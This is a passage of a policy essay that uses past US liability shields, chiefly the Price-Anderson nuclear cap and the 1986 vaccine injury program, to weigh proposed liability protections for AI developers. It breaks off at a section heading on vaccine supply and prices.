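# What Past Industry Immunity Laws Predict About Liability Shields for AI Developers

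## How liability shields work and how to judge their results

A liability shield is a law that stops or limits lawsuits for harm against a class of defendants. In the United States, most such lawsuits rest on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation and is mostly state law and mostly made by judges. Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called preemption, and has repeatedly done so to protect particular industries. Supporters usually argue that the industry would otherwise shrink, leave the market or face fifty sets of rules. They now make similar arguments for limiting the liability of AI developers and for overriding state AI laws, as the White House AI framework of March 2026 proposes.

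We can check the argument against what happened in seven older cases: nuclear power, vaccines, small aircraft, online platforms, firearms, mortgage lending, and, taken together, medical devices and pesticides. For each case, we can ask whether the promised benefit arrived, what happened to safety and lawsuits, and who later won exceptions.

Congress has shielded many more groups than these. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) describes thirteen statutes, from a 1976 law for makers of swine flu vaccine to a 2020 law for volunteer health workers in the Covid-19 emergency. Others protect food donors, suppliers of material for medical implants, companies facing suits over the Y2K computer glitch, and the airlines after the September 11 attacks. The list is not presented as complete, and it omits the nuclear,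 small-aircraft and online-platform shields.

### What a lawsuit does

A tort suit moves the cost of an injury from the person who suffered it to the person who caused it. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbor's property may owe the neighbor $3,000. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, courts can add money for pain and suffering and, where the conduct was egregious, punitive damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives people a reason to be careful.

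Lawsuits also produce information. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) illustrates the value of this information with prescription drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, but new risks emerge once a larger and more varied population takes it, and the agency has limited means to monitor about 11,000 drugs. Lawsuits reveal some of those risks, and the agency can then act on them.

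A shield that gets a case dismissed at the complaint stage also prevents discovery. *Removing Torts* (2025), by the law professor Betsy Grey, gives the example of September 11. Congress limited the airlines' liability and steered victims toward a compensation fund, which closed off one of the main ways to investigate what had gone wrong. The 9/11 Commission later made forty-one recommendations on national security but did not specifically address the airlines' failures.

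Most tort claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove a lack of care. If a soda bottle explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass, the manufacturer owes damages even if its factory took every reasonable precaution. Courts are more hesitant to apply strict liability when the complaint is about a product's design rather than a flaw in one unit. Most of them weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which makes the test much closer to negligence.

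### The forms a shield can take

The most complete protection is immunity, a rule that a defendant cannot be held liable for a defined kind of harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online platforms immunity for what their users post. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 gives gun makers and sellers immunity for crimes others commit with their products. Immunity usually has carve-outs, which are exceptions that legislators include at passage or opponents later win from a legislature or court. For example, several states protected health workers in emergencies from claims of ordinary negligence, but not from claims of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

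A liability cap allows lawsuits but limits the damages, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear accidents. A statute of repose sets a deadline for suing that runs from the sale of the product rather than from the injury, so the right to sue can expire before anyone is hurt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 set such a deadline for small aircraft.

A safe harbor protects defendants only if they meet stated conditions. In 2005, for example, Congress gave gun owners some protection from lawsuits if they secured their weapons with a storage or safety device. This kind of shield can itself encourage care, because an owner who leaves a gun unsecured loses the protection.

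Compensation funds pay injured people without an ordinary lawsuit. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created one, and the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 included a limited one alongside its immunity for emergency medical products. A fund can displace litigation almost entirely. Grey reports that 97% of those eligible filed with the September 11 fund, while fewer than ninety people sued. Most shields do not include a fund. Occasionally the government takes the defendant's place instead. Under the 1976 swine flu law, injured people sought compensation from the United States, which could in some circumstances recover the money from the manufacturer.

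Preemption can displace state regulation as well as state lawsuits, and its effect depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Federal banking regulators imposed something close to a ceiling in 2004, when they overrode state predatory lending laws for national banks. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 and the federal pesticide statute, the dispute is over when federal approval of a product blocks state suits about it. Much also depends on the savings clause, the provision listing the state laws or claims that a preemption statute leaves alone. The savings clause in the 2020 law for volunteer health workers spared state laws that gave the volunteers greater protection from liability, so states could increase that protection but not reduce it.

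### What a shield does to the incentive to take care

Suppose a firm runs a plant that has a 2% chance each year of an accident doing $100 million of harm to other people. A safety measure costing $0.6 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The measure is worth having because it prevents $1 million of expected harm a year for $0.6 million. Under strict liability, the firm's decision to buy it depends on how much the firm would have to pay after an accident.

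| Firm | Payment after an accident | Expected payment per year without the measure | With the measure | Saving | Buys it at $0.6 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully liable and able to pay | $100 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | Yes |
| Liability capped at $50 million | $50 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| No cap, assets of $40 million | $40 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | No |
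| Immune | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The break-even point is $60 million. A cap of $70 million would not change this particular decision, but any cap below $60 million would have the same harmful effect on it as a cap of zero.

The third row is the judgment-proof problem, which *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out formally. A firm that cannot pay all the damages it owes treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so bankruptcy caps what it pays even without a statute. A statutory cap of $50 million would make no difference to a firm with $40 million. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance to cover the gap, because three-fifths of the premium for $100 million of cover would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear.

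These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that buys the measure owes nothing after an accident, provided a court would treat the measure as part of reasonable care. Spending $0.6 million therefore saves the firm its whole expected payment instead of half. The capped firm avoids $1 million and the $40 million firm avoids $0.8 million, so both buy, and the break-even payment falls to $30 million. The immune firm still has no liability to avoid, so it does not buy. This is Shavell's result that inability to pay does less damage under negligence. Because negligence is the more common rule, the table somewhat overstates the effect of a cap in practice.

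A negligence rule works only if the court can tell that the safety measure was missing and that a careful firm would have had it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the rule also fails to limit the scale of a dangerous business. Suppose the plant earns $1.2 million a year before safety costs and $0.6 million after paying for the measure. The owner keeps running it, even though the remaining expected harm to others is $1 million a year and society as a whole loses $0.4 million. Strict liability would close the plant because the owner would have to pay for that harm.

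If a regulator requires the measure and enforces the rule, all four firms in the table will take it. Compulsory insurance can also work if the insurer can check for the measure and cut the premium from $2 million to $1 million for firms that take it. If the insurer cannot check, a firm pays the same premium either way and has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. Regulation has a similar limit, because an agency can only require precautions it knows about. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation suffices alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. A shield should therefore reduce safety least where a competent regulator already demands most of what a court would.

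There is also an economic case for shields, based on the fact that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from entering a market or innovating, even where the public would gain more from the innovation than the firm would. They propose setting safety standards in advance and letting compliance reduce the penalty or, in some situations, block the suit altogether. This supports a safe harbor tied to a real standard much more than it supports unconditional immunity.

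### Why the record is hard to read

Industries tend to ask for protection when they are already in trouble. An industry at a low point will often recover somewhat whatever Congress does, and a shield passed then gets credit for the recovery. If the industry keeps shrinking, supporters can say it would have shrunk faster without the shield. Congress also rarely passes a shield without other measures. The law that capped the airlines' liability, passed eleven days after the September 11 attacks, included $5 billion in direct aid, so their later fortunes cannot show what the cap alone achieved.

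A federal shield usually covers the whole country at once, which leaves no unshielded states to compare. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Offline Antecedents for Platform Liability* accepts that nobody can know exactly how judges would have developed the law on online platforms without the immunity. State shields are easier to study. Thirty states protected businesses from Covid-19 exposure suits in 2020 and 2021, on the theory that fear of litigation would keep them closed. Grey finds no noticeable difference in recovery between protected and unprotected businesses, and the expected wave of suits never came. States that passed shields may have differed from the rest in other ways, so I conclude only that the promised benefit was too small to see.

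The best evidence comes from studies that use a comparison group, and a study of medical implants has a good one. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had sold it the raw polymer. Large suppliers of such materials began to leave the implant market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the center of the litigation. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by U.S. firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the decline.

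Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not an estimate of the law's effect, but it supports the case for a narrow shield because the suppliers earned little from implants, faced large claims over them and could easily leave the market. It is weak support for shields in general. Galasso and Luo also cite two broader studies in which greater liability was associated with *more* research spending or patenting on average, probably because liability gives firms a reason to invent safer products.

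Safety is harder to measure than patents because firms seldom publish what they spend on it, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of 45 leading medical device makers, used reports of deaths and injuries and the wording of patents. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the firms being sued became about 40% less likely to seek FDA clearance or approval for new products in the affected categories. The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than their earlier ones, an improvement that a count of new products would miss.

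Injury counts can also mislead because a shield may reduce the number of *known* injuries without making anyone safer. The study found that public access to injury reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation, and litigation uncovers hazards.

### Grey's test for removing tort claims

Grey proposes that legislatures start from a presumption against immunity and make specific findings on four matters before granting it. The first is the public interest that immunity would serve. Grey gives heavy weight to keeping vaccines or health workers available in an epidemic, and less to helping gyms and bars reopen.

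Lawmakers should then establish how serious the threat from lawsuits is by looking at the industry's claims history, its insurance, and the chance that plaintiffs could prove their case. An industry's own statement that liability would crush it is not adequate evidence. Many Covid-19 exposure claims would have failed even without a shield, because plaintiffs could rarely prove where the infection came from.

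The third question is what deterrence, compensation and accountability the public would lose, and whether anything else would provide them. Regulation may be limited or underfunded, and customers often lack the information to punish a careless seller. New York's attorney general found that pandemic immunity may have led nursing homes to make "financially motivated" decisions. If some immunity still seems warranted, the last step is to limit the defendants, claims and degree of fault it covers, and how long it lasts. A sunset clause, for example, makes the law expire unless legislators renew it. Lawmakers should also ask whether a subsidy or tax credit would help the industry without taking away anyone's right to sue.

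The test does not assign weights to its questions, so two legislatures could give the same answers and still vote differently. It also uses insurance figures mainly to gauge how exposed the industry is. The worked example suggests that the same figures could also help show whether a firm already has a partial shield, as a firm with few assets and little insurance does.

The second inquiry is hardest for new technologies because they have no claims history. Grey suggests consulting an independent expert committee where one is available. As a warning, Grey cites some scholars' calls to give makers of self-driving cars immunity so that the industry could grow. Grey considers those calls premature because technical problems, rather than lawsuits, probably held the cars back.

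## Nuclear power: the Price-Anderson Act of 1957

The first of the seven industries was so new that it had no claims history. Until 1954 the federal government owned every reactor in the United States and insured itself. That year the Atomic Energy Act opened the industry to private companies licensed by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that both regulated and promoted nuclear power. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act limited how much those companies, and anyone who built or supplied their plants, would have to pay after an accident.

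### Why Congress acted

General Electric, which wanted to sell reactors, raised the insurance problem with Congress in 1954. An accident could do more damage than any manufacturer or insurer could pay for, and nobody could estimate how likely one was. In response, insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million of coverage for each plant. The most any American industry had been able to buy before was $15 million. Utilities and reactor makers still wanted protection against larger losses. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes how they argued for it in the hearings of 1955 and 1956.

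The evidence that companies would not build without help was mixed. In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, testified that the lack of insurance would not hold up the company's planned reactor, though it might deter smaller firms. By March 1956, when two relief bills were before Congress, Searing was saying that the company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Yet an expert panel had advised Congress that January that insurance would not delay anything for at least two or three years, and that a federal program should be a last resort. The companies may have been sincere, but they were speaking to the lawmakers who would decide how much help to give them. Such statements would not have been enough to meet Grey's test.

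Supporters expected the need for government cover to be temporary. Earle Mills, president of the engineering firm Foster Wheeler, wanted it only until experience had reduced the risks to "reasonable commercial dimensions". Congress therefore limited the Atomic Energy Commission's authority to cover new reactors to ten years.

Congress chose the size of the cap without calculating it. AEC staff wanted the government's promise to be unlimited, and told Congress that any specific figure had "no sound basis". James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because it would not frighten colleagues worried about the budget. The AEC then estimated that a complete release of radioactive material from a 200-megawatt plant could cause $180 million to $900 million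 in property damage. Two plants of that size or larger were already being planned or built. In March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory's WASH-740 study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the law that summer knowing that the cap might fall far short of the damage from a serious accident.

### How the protection works

Under the 1957 law, a company running a large reactor had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most it could get. The government promised to pay the next $500 million in damages. No one was liable for anything beyond that $560 million, so the victims of a larger accident would have had to share the money and ask Congress for more.

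The cover extended to everyone who might be legally responsible, including the firms that designed the plant or supplied its parts. This arrangement, called channeling, gives suppliers something close to immunity, because the operator's insurance pays the claims whoever was at fault. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Bailey, Blake and colleagues, 1998), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, notes that a victim can bring a claim to the operator without suing all the other companies.

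In 1966 Congress made claims easier to win after the worst accidents. If regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies give up defenses such as the victim's carelessness or a short deadline for suing. Claimants then have to prove only that the accident caused their injury. Regulators have ruled on this once, deciding that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify.

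The largest change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with money from the industry. If an accident at any large plant exhausts that plant's private insurance, the owner of every large reactor in the country must now pay a share of the remaining damages. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident.

| Year | Private insurance per site | Next layer | Cap |
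| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | $60 million | $500 million from the government | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million from each of 80 reactors | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million per reactor | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million from each of 95 reactors, plus a 5% surcharge | $16.3 billion |

The government's share for large reactors ended in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth. The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), which adds that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for the full amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed to consider further compensation but has not said where the money would come from.

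Pooling gives each reactor owner very little extra reason to prevent an accident at its own plant, though it also gives the owner a reason to care about the other plants. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $100 million as everyone else, or 1% of the harm.

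### Why a ten-year law will last until 2065

Congress has renewed the program five times, in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The first two extensions were for ten years each, and the 2024 extension was for forty. It was part of a March spending law, not the ADVANCE Act, the nuclear licensing law that followed in July.

One reason for the renewals is that private insurance never grew enough to replace the cap. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1957, so the original $60 million of cover would be worth about $670 million today, more than the $500 million that insurers now offer for each site. Experience has not helped as much as Mills hoped, because several decades without a catastrophe provide little evidence about an event that might happen once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation.

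The politics also favored renewal. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for a group of nuclear contractors, stresses that every amendment increased the protection of the public. Supporters could therefore present an extension as a gain for accident victims. If the law had expired, existing plants would still have been protected from unlimited claims for as long as they operated. Only new plants and new government contracts would have lost protection.

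Congress faced a deadline for renewing the Price-Anderson Act because the law also covered government contractors. Private companies and universities run the federal nuclear weapons sites and laboratories, and the Department of Energy covers their liability under the Act. When its authority to do so lapsed in August 1987, the University of California signed new contracts under a weaker federal guarantee rather than close three national laboratories. General Electric refused a contract on the same terms. During a later lapse, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the power industry's association, lobbied against short renewals for government contractors alone because it feared these would delay renewal for new power plants.

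Even Chet Holifield, the only dissenter on the congressional committee in 1956, later defended the law. He had argued that it would let companies take undue risks with public safety, and had wanted the government to build the first reactors at isolated sites.

The 1957 arrangement still applies, almost unchanged, to reactors below 100 megawatts, including some of the small designs that companies now hope to sell. Their owners pay no retrospective premiums, and their liability is still capped at $560 million. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, one private policy of at most $74 million would cover all six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors at a plant, and the government would pay any further damages up to the cap.

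### Whether the cap created the industry

Nuclear power grew after 1957 and still supplies about a fifth of American electricity. The strongest evidence that the law contributed to this growth comes from a lawsuit by its opponents. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the law's liability cap unconstitutionally took away their right to full compensation. To bring the case, they had to show that the law was responsible for the plants, and the trial court found a substantial likelihood that Duke would not finish them without it. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that finding and upheld the cap, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages exceeded it. The finding deserves some weight, but it rested heavily on what the industry had told Congress. Neither side was well placed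 to dispute it, because the neighbors needed it to bring their case and the industry had been making the same claim since 1956.

Japan's 1961 compensation law made reactor operators liable without limit, five years before the country's first commercial reactor opened, and Japan still built more than fifty. But the law also channeled liability away from suppliers and provided for government help to an operator that could not pay. This suggests that companies needed those two protections more than a cap on liability. It also agrees with the implant study by Galasso and Luo, in which suppliers with little to gain were the first to leave.

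U.S. utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, even though the liability cap remained in force. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. Protection from lawsuits may have helped the industry start, but it did not make new plants affordable.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

A cap on liability works like free insurance for damages above the cap. Economists' estimates of what that insurance would cost differ by as much as a factor of 100. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap of 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got $13.3 million and $2.3 million, respectively. The Congressional Budget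 Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so an annual subsidy estimated at $22 million comes to $2.75 per megawatt-hour, while one estimated at $600,000 comes to less than eight cents.

Changes in the cap explain some of the gap, but most of it comes from trying to price an event that has never happened in the United States. The first two papers extrapolate from the premiums that insurers charge for ordinary accidents to losses that no insurer covers, and small changes in the assumptions behind that extrapolation produce large changes in the estimate.

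A rough calculation shows that the expected harm above the liability cap depends heavily on how many core-damage accidents are severe. The NRC's draft report to Congress, which Chairman Hanson approved in his *Response Sheet* (2021), gives a 5% chance of an accident that damages a reactor core over ten years. Spread across 94 reactors, that is about one such accident per 19,000 years of reactor operation. If the worst accidents do $100 billion of harm above the cap, and one core-damage accident in ten is that bad, the expected uncovered harm is about $530,000 per reactor per year. It is $5.3 million if all of them are that bad, and $53,000 if only one in a hundred is. Three Mile Island damaged its core severely but released little radiation, while the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage by the NRC draft's figures. There have been too few accidents to say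 which outcome is typical.

These sums also overstate how much compensation victims lose because of the cap. A utility with $20 billion in assets could not pay a $100 billion claim under any law, which is the judgment-proof problem described earlier. The pool may leave victims of some accidents better off, since it can collect $16.3 billion and a smaller owner might have gone bankrupt before paying that much. Victims lose the most to the cap when the owner could have paid more than the pool.

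### What the system has paid

The retrospective premiums have never been used, because no accident has exhausted a plant's private insurance. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, according to the draft that Hanson approved. The largest share, about $71 million, was for the Three Mile Island accident, including $29 million in expenses.

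The early payments after that accident were quick. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom sent back the unspent money. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. Health claims, which required proof of what had caused an illness, fared much worse. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they attributed to the accident, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed the cases for lack of evidence that the radiation doses had been high enough. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, twenty-four years after the accident.

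The weapons sites have cost more. When Congress debated renewal in 1987, payments under the contractors' part of the law had totaled only about $1.5 million in thirty years, and one House committee took this as a sign that the program saved money. Two years later the Department of Energy settled with the neighbors of its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, for about $78 million. Brown reports a later settlement of about $325 million over Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver. Payments before 1987 had been low because the neighbors knew so little about contamination at secret facilities.

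Contractors at these sites have less at stake than utilities because the department reimburses all of their liability. In 1988, after severe criticism of safety at the sites, some members of Congress wanted to let the government recover its payments from contractors. Congress chose civil and criminal penalties instead. In 2005 it rejected a narrower House proposal to recover the money in cases of intentional misconduct. The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that its guarantee supports nuclear safety. The Fernald and Rocky Flats settlements do not support that claim, though they do not prove that the guarantee caused the contamination. Both plants were old, were under pressure to produce weapons, and had no independent regulator like the NRC.

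### Did shared premiums make operators police one another?

The trial judge in the Duke Power case thought the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court disagreed, pointing to federal licensing and the owner's losses if a plant were destroyed. Three Mile Island soon illustrated the second point. Cleaning up the site cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid on the public's claims.

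A more ambitious argument is that the law improved safety by giving each company a stake in every other company's plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) presents nuclear power as a successful precedent for this kind of private oversight. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The utilities also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that collects and spreads good practice. After one utility's managers ignored warnings, INPO raised those warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

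The timing gives little support to the idea that shared premiums led the industry to create INPO. Congress created the premiums in 1975, and the industry set up no comparable body for the next four years. It founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island and soon after a presidential commission had called on the industry to set and police its own standards.

The sums were also small. In 1979 the most an owner could owe for someone else's accident was $5 million per reactor. Even the present maximum of $166 million, including the surcharge, is a weak incentive because an owner is so unlikely to have to pay it. If one core-damage accident in ten were severe enough to trigger the full payment, the other 94 reactors would together produce such an accident about once in 2,000 years. The expected cost would be roughly $83,000 per reactor per year, less than a tenth of the $1.1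 million that a single-reactor site pays for its ordinary liability insurance. Companies with many reactors have more reason to worry, since an owner of twenty could owe $3.3 billion. But the owners had a much greater shared interest in avoiding a second accident that might lead regulators or voters to shut every plant.

Insurance does seem to have strengthened INPO in another way. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, requires its members to belong to INPO. It mainly insures damage to the plants themselves. The Price-Anderson Act does not require this kind of cover, and the NRC made large policies compulsory only after Three Mile Island. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's shared reputation and the constant threat of regulation.

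American reactors became more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The NRC tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning in the same years, so its effect is hard to separate from INPO's. The most plausible explanation is that the 1979 accident frightened the industry into policing itself, federal licensing gave INPO's warnings force, and property insurance kept companies from leaving INPO. The shared premiums probably contributed little.

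### What lawsuits and state powers survived

For its first three decades, the Price-Anderson Act left state courts to decide most tort claims over nuclear accidents. Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and in 1974 her body and apartment were contaminated. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could punish unsafe conduct at a nuclear plant. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal control of safety did not block punitive damages under state law, largely because Congress had assumed in 1957 that state tort law would still apply.

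States had less power to regulate. A year earlier, in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Court had held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But it upheld a 1976 California law that barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. California had defended the law on economic grounds, arguing that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become unreliable and expensive. States had always decided which power plants they needed, so a state could refuse a nuclear plant for economic reasons, but it could not set its own radiation standards for one.

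In 1988, Congress narrowed the *Silkwood* ruling by barring punitive damages in cases where the government would pay. It also let defendants move nuclear accident cases to federal court. In a 2021 draft report, the NRC asked Congress to clarify whether the bar on punitive damages extends to every company with a federal indemnity agreement.

Courts also disagree about whether the Act displaces state claims when plaintiffs have not proved a "nuclear incident" as the Act defines it. In the Rocky Flats case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that landowners who had not proved one could still sue for nuisance under state law. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2021, so more than sixty years after the Act passed, companies still could not be sure which state claims it displaced.

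## Vaccines: the 1986 injury compensation law and the 2005 emergency shield

Vaccine makers won legal protection in the middle of a wave of lawsuits, unlike nuclear companies, which won theirs before anyone had sued them over a reactor accident. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 covers routine vaccines, including the yearly flu shot. In return for protecting the makers, Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines. In 2005 it added a second shield for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies, which protects companies more and offers injured people much less.

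### The whooping cough lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis part contained whole killed bacteria and often gave children a fever. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, parents and television programs also blamed it for seizures and permanent brain damage. Researchers later found that some of these children had a genetic form of epilepsy, but nobody could test for it at the time.

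Makers of the DTP vaccine faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) reports that two of the three American manufacturers then stopped selling the vaccine, and that the third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. The country ran short of the vaccine when Lederle had production problems in 1984.

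*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning 1994) measured what the lawsuits added to the price of DTP by comparing it with a version without the pertussis component. That component cost very little to make, so a widening gap between the two prices mostly reflected liability. By this measure, liability accounted for up to 90% of the price of DTP at its peak. Parents who bought a dose were in effect also buying insurance against injury, and that insurance was worth less to them than it cost. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunized against polio and the three DTP diseases.

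By Grey's test, vaccine makers had a much stronger case for a shield than the nuclear industry had. They had a claims history, two companies had left the market, and a shortage endangers children uninvolved in any lawsuit. Lederle's estimate deserves less weight because a company's guess at what it might owe may differ from what courts would have awarded.

Defenders of the industry also objected that juries were second-guessing public health policy. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) criticized two verdicts from 1984 that assumed American vaccine policy should have been different. That year, a Kansas jury awarded $10 million to a man who caught polio after his daughter received the live oral vaccine. His lawyers argued that the older vaccine, made from killed virus, was safer. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1986, but by then Congress was close to passing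 the Act.

### How a claim works

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The petition names the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the program, review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. One of eight special masters, who act much like judges, then decides the case without a jury.

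The special master starts with the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal list of 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. If the petitioner has a listed injury and the symptoms began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner must prove that the vaccine caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), this requires a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of events showing that it did so in this case, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. Petitioners never have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

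Successful petitioners receive medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. The program also pays petitioners' lawyers, even in most losing cases, as long as the claim had a reasonable basis. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine carries a tax of $2.25.

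A petitioner who accepts the judgment gives up the right to sue. One who rejects it, or who withdraws after 240 days without a decision, can sue the manufacturer, but the Act allows few claims. A plaintiff can still argue that a particular batch was badly made. A claim of inadequate warning usually fails if the company followed federal rules and warned the doctor. Courts can award punitive damages only for conduct such as fraud, hiding information or breaking those federal rules.

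### How *Bruesewitz* closed design claims

For more than twenty years, it was unclear whether people could sue over a vaccine's design. The 1986 Act protects manufacturers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings, but it does not define "unavoidable". A side effect might be unavoidable because no better vaccine was possible, or only because this vaccine always carries the risk.

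Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, at five months old. She began having seizures within a day, had more than 100 over the next month, and remained disabled. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, the year the health department removed her seizure disorder from the injury table. The special master rejected their claim in 2002. They then sued in Pennsylvania, arguing that Lederle should have sold a safer design.

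The Supreme Court ruled against them by 6 to 2. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company could avoid any side effect by designing a different vaccine, so the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing if plaintiffs could challenge the design. The Act also mentions two of the three usual grounds for suing over a product, manufacturing and warnings, but not the third, design. Scalia added that manufacturers had agreed to a tax on their vaccines in exchange for protection, and would have gained little if design suits had continued.

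Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have made the manufacturer prove in each case that no feasible alternative could remove the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. She warned in dissent, the New York Times reported, that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody ensured that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, but it does not require the best available design. When only one or two companies make a vaccine, competition does not ensure that they improve it either.

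Scalia answered that Sotomayor's test was too vague for judges to apply, because nobody could say how much extra cost or lost protection was too much. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, thought juries knew less about vaccine design than the federal agencies did. The ruling spared companies many weak lawsuits as well as any strong ones. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, it probably ended thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which the program had already found no evidence.

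### Supply, prices and research

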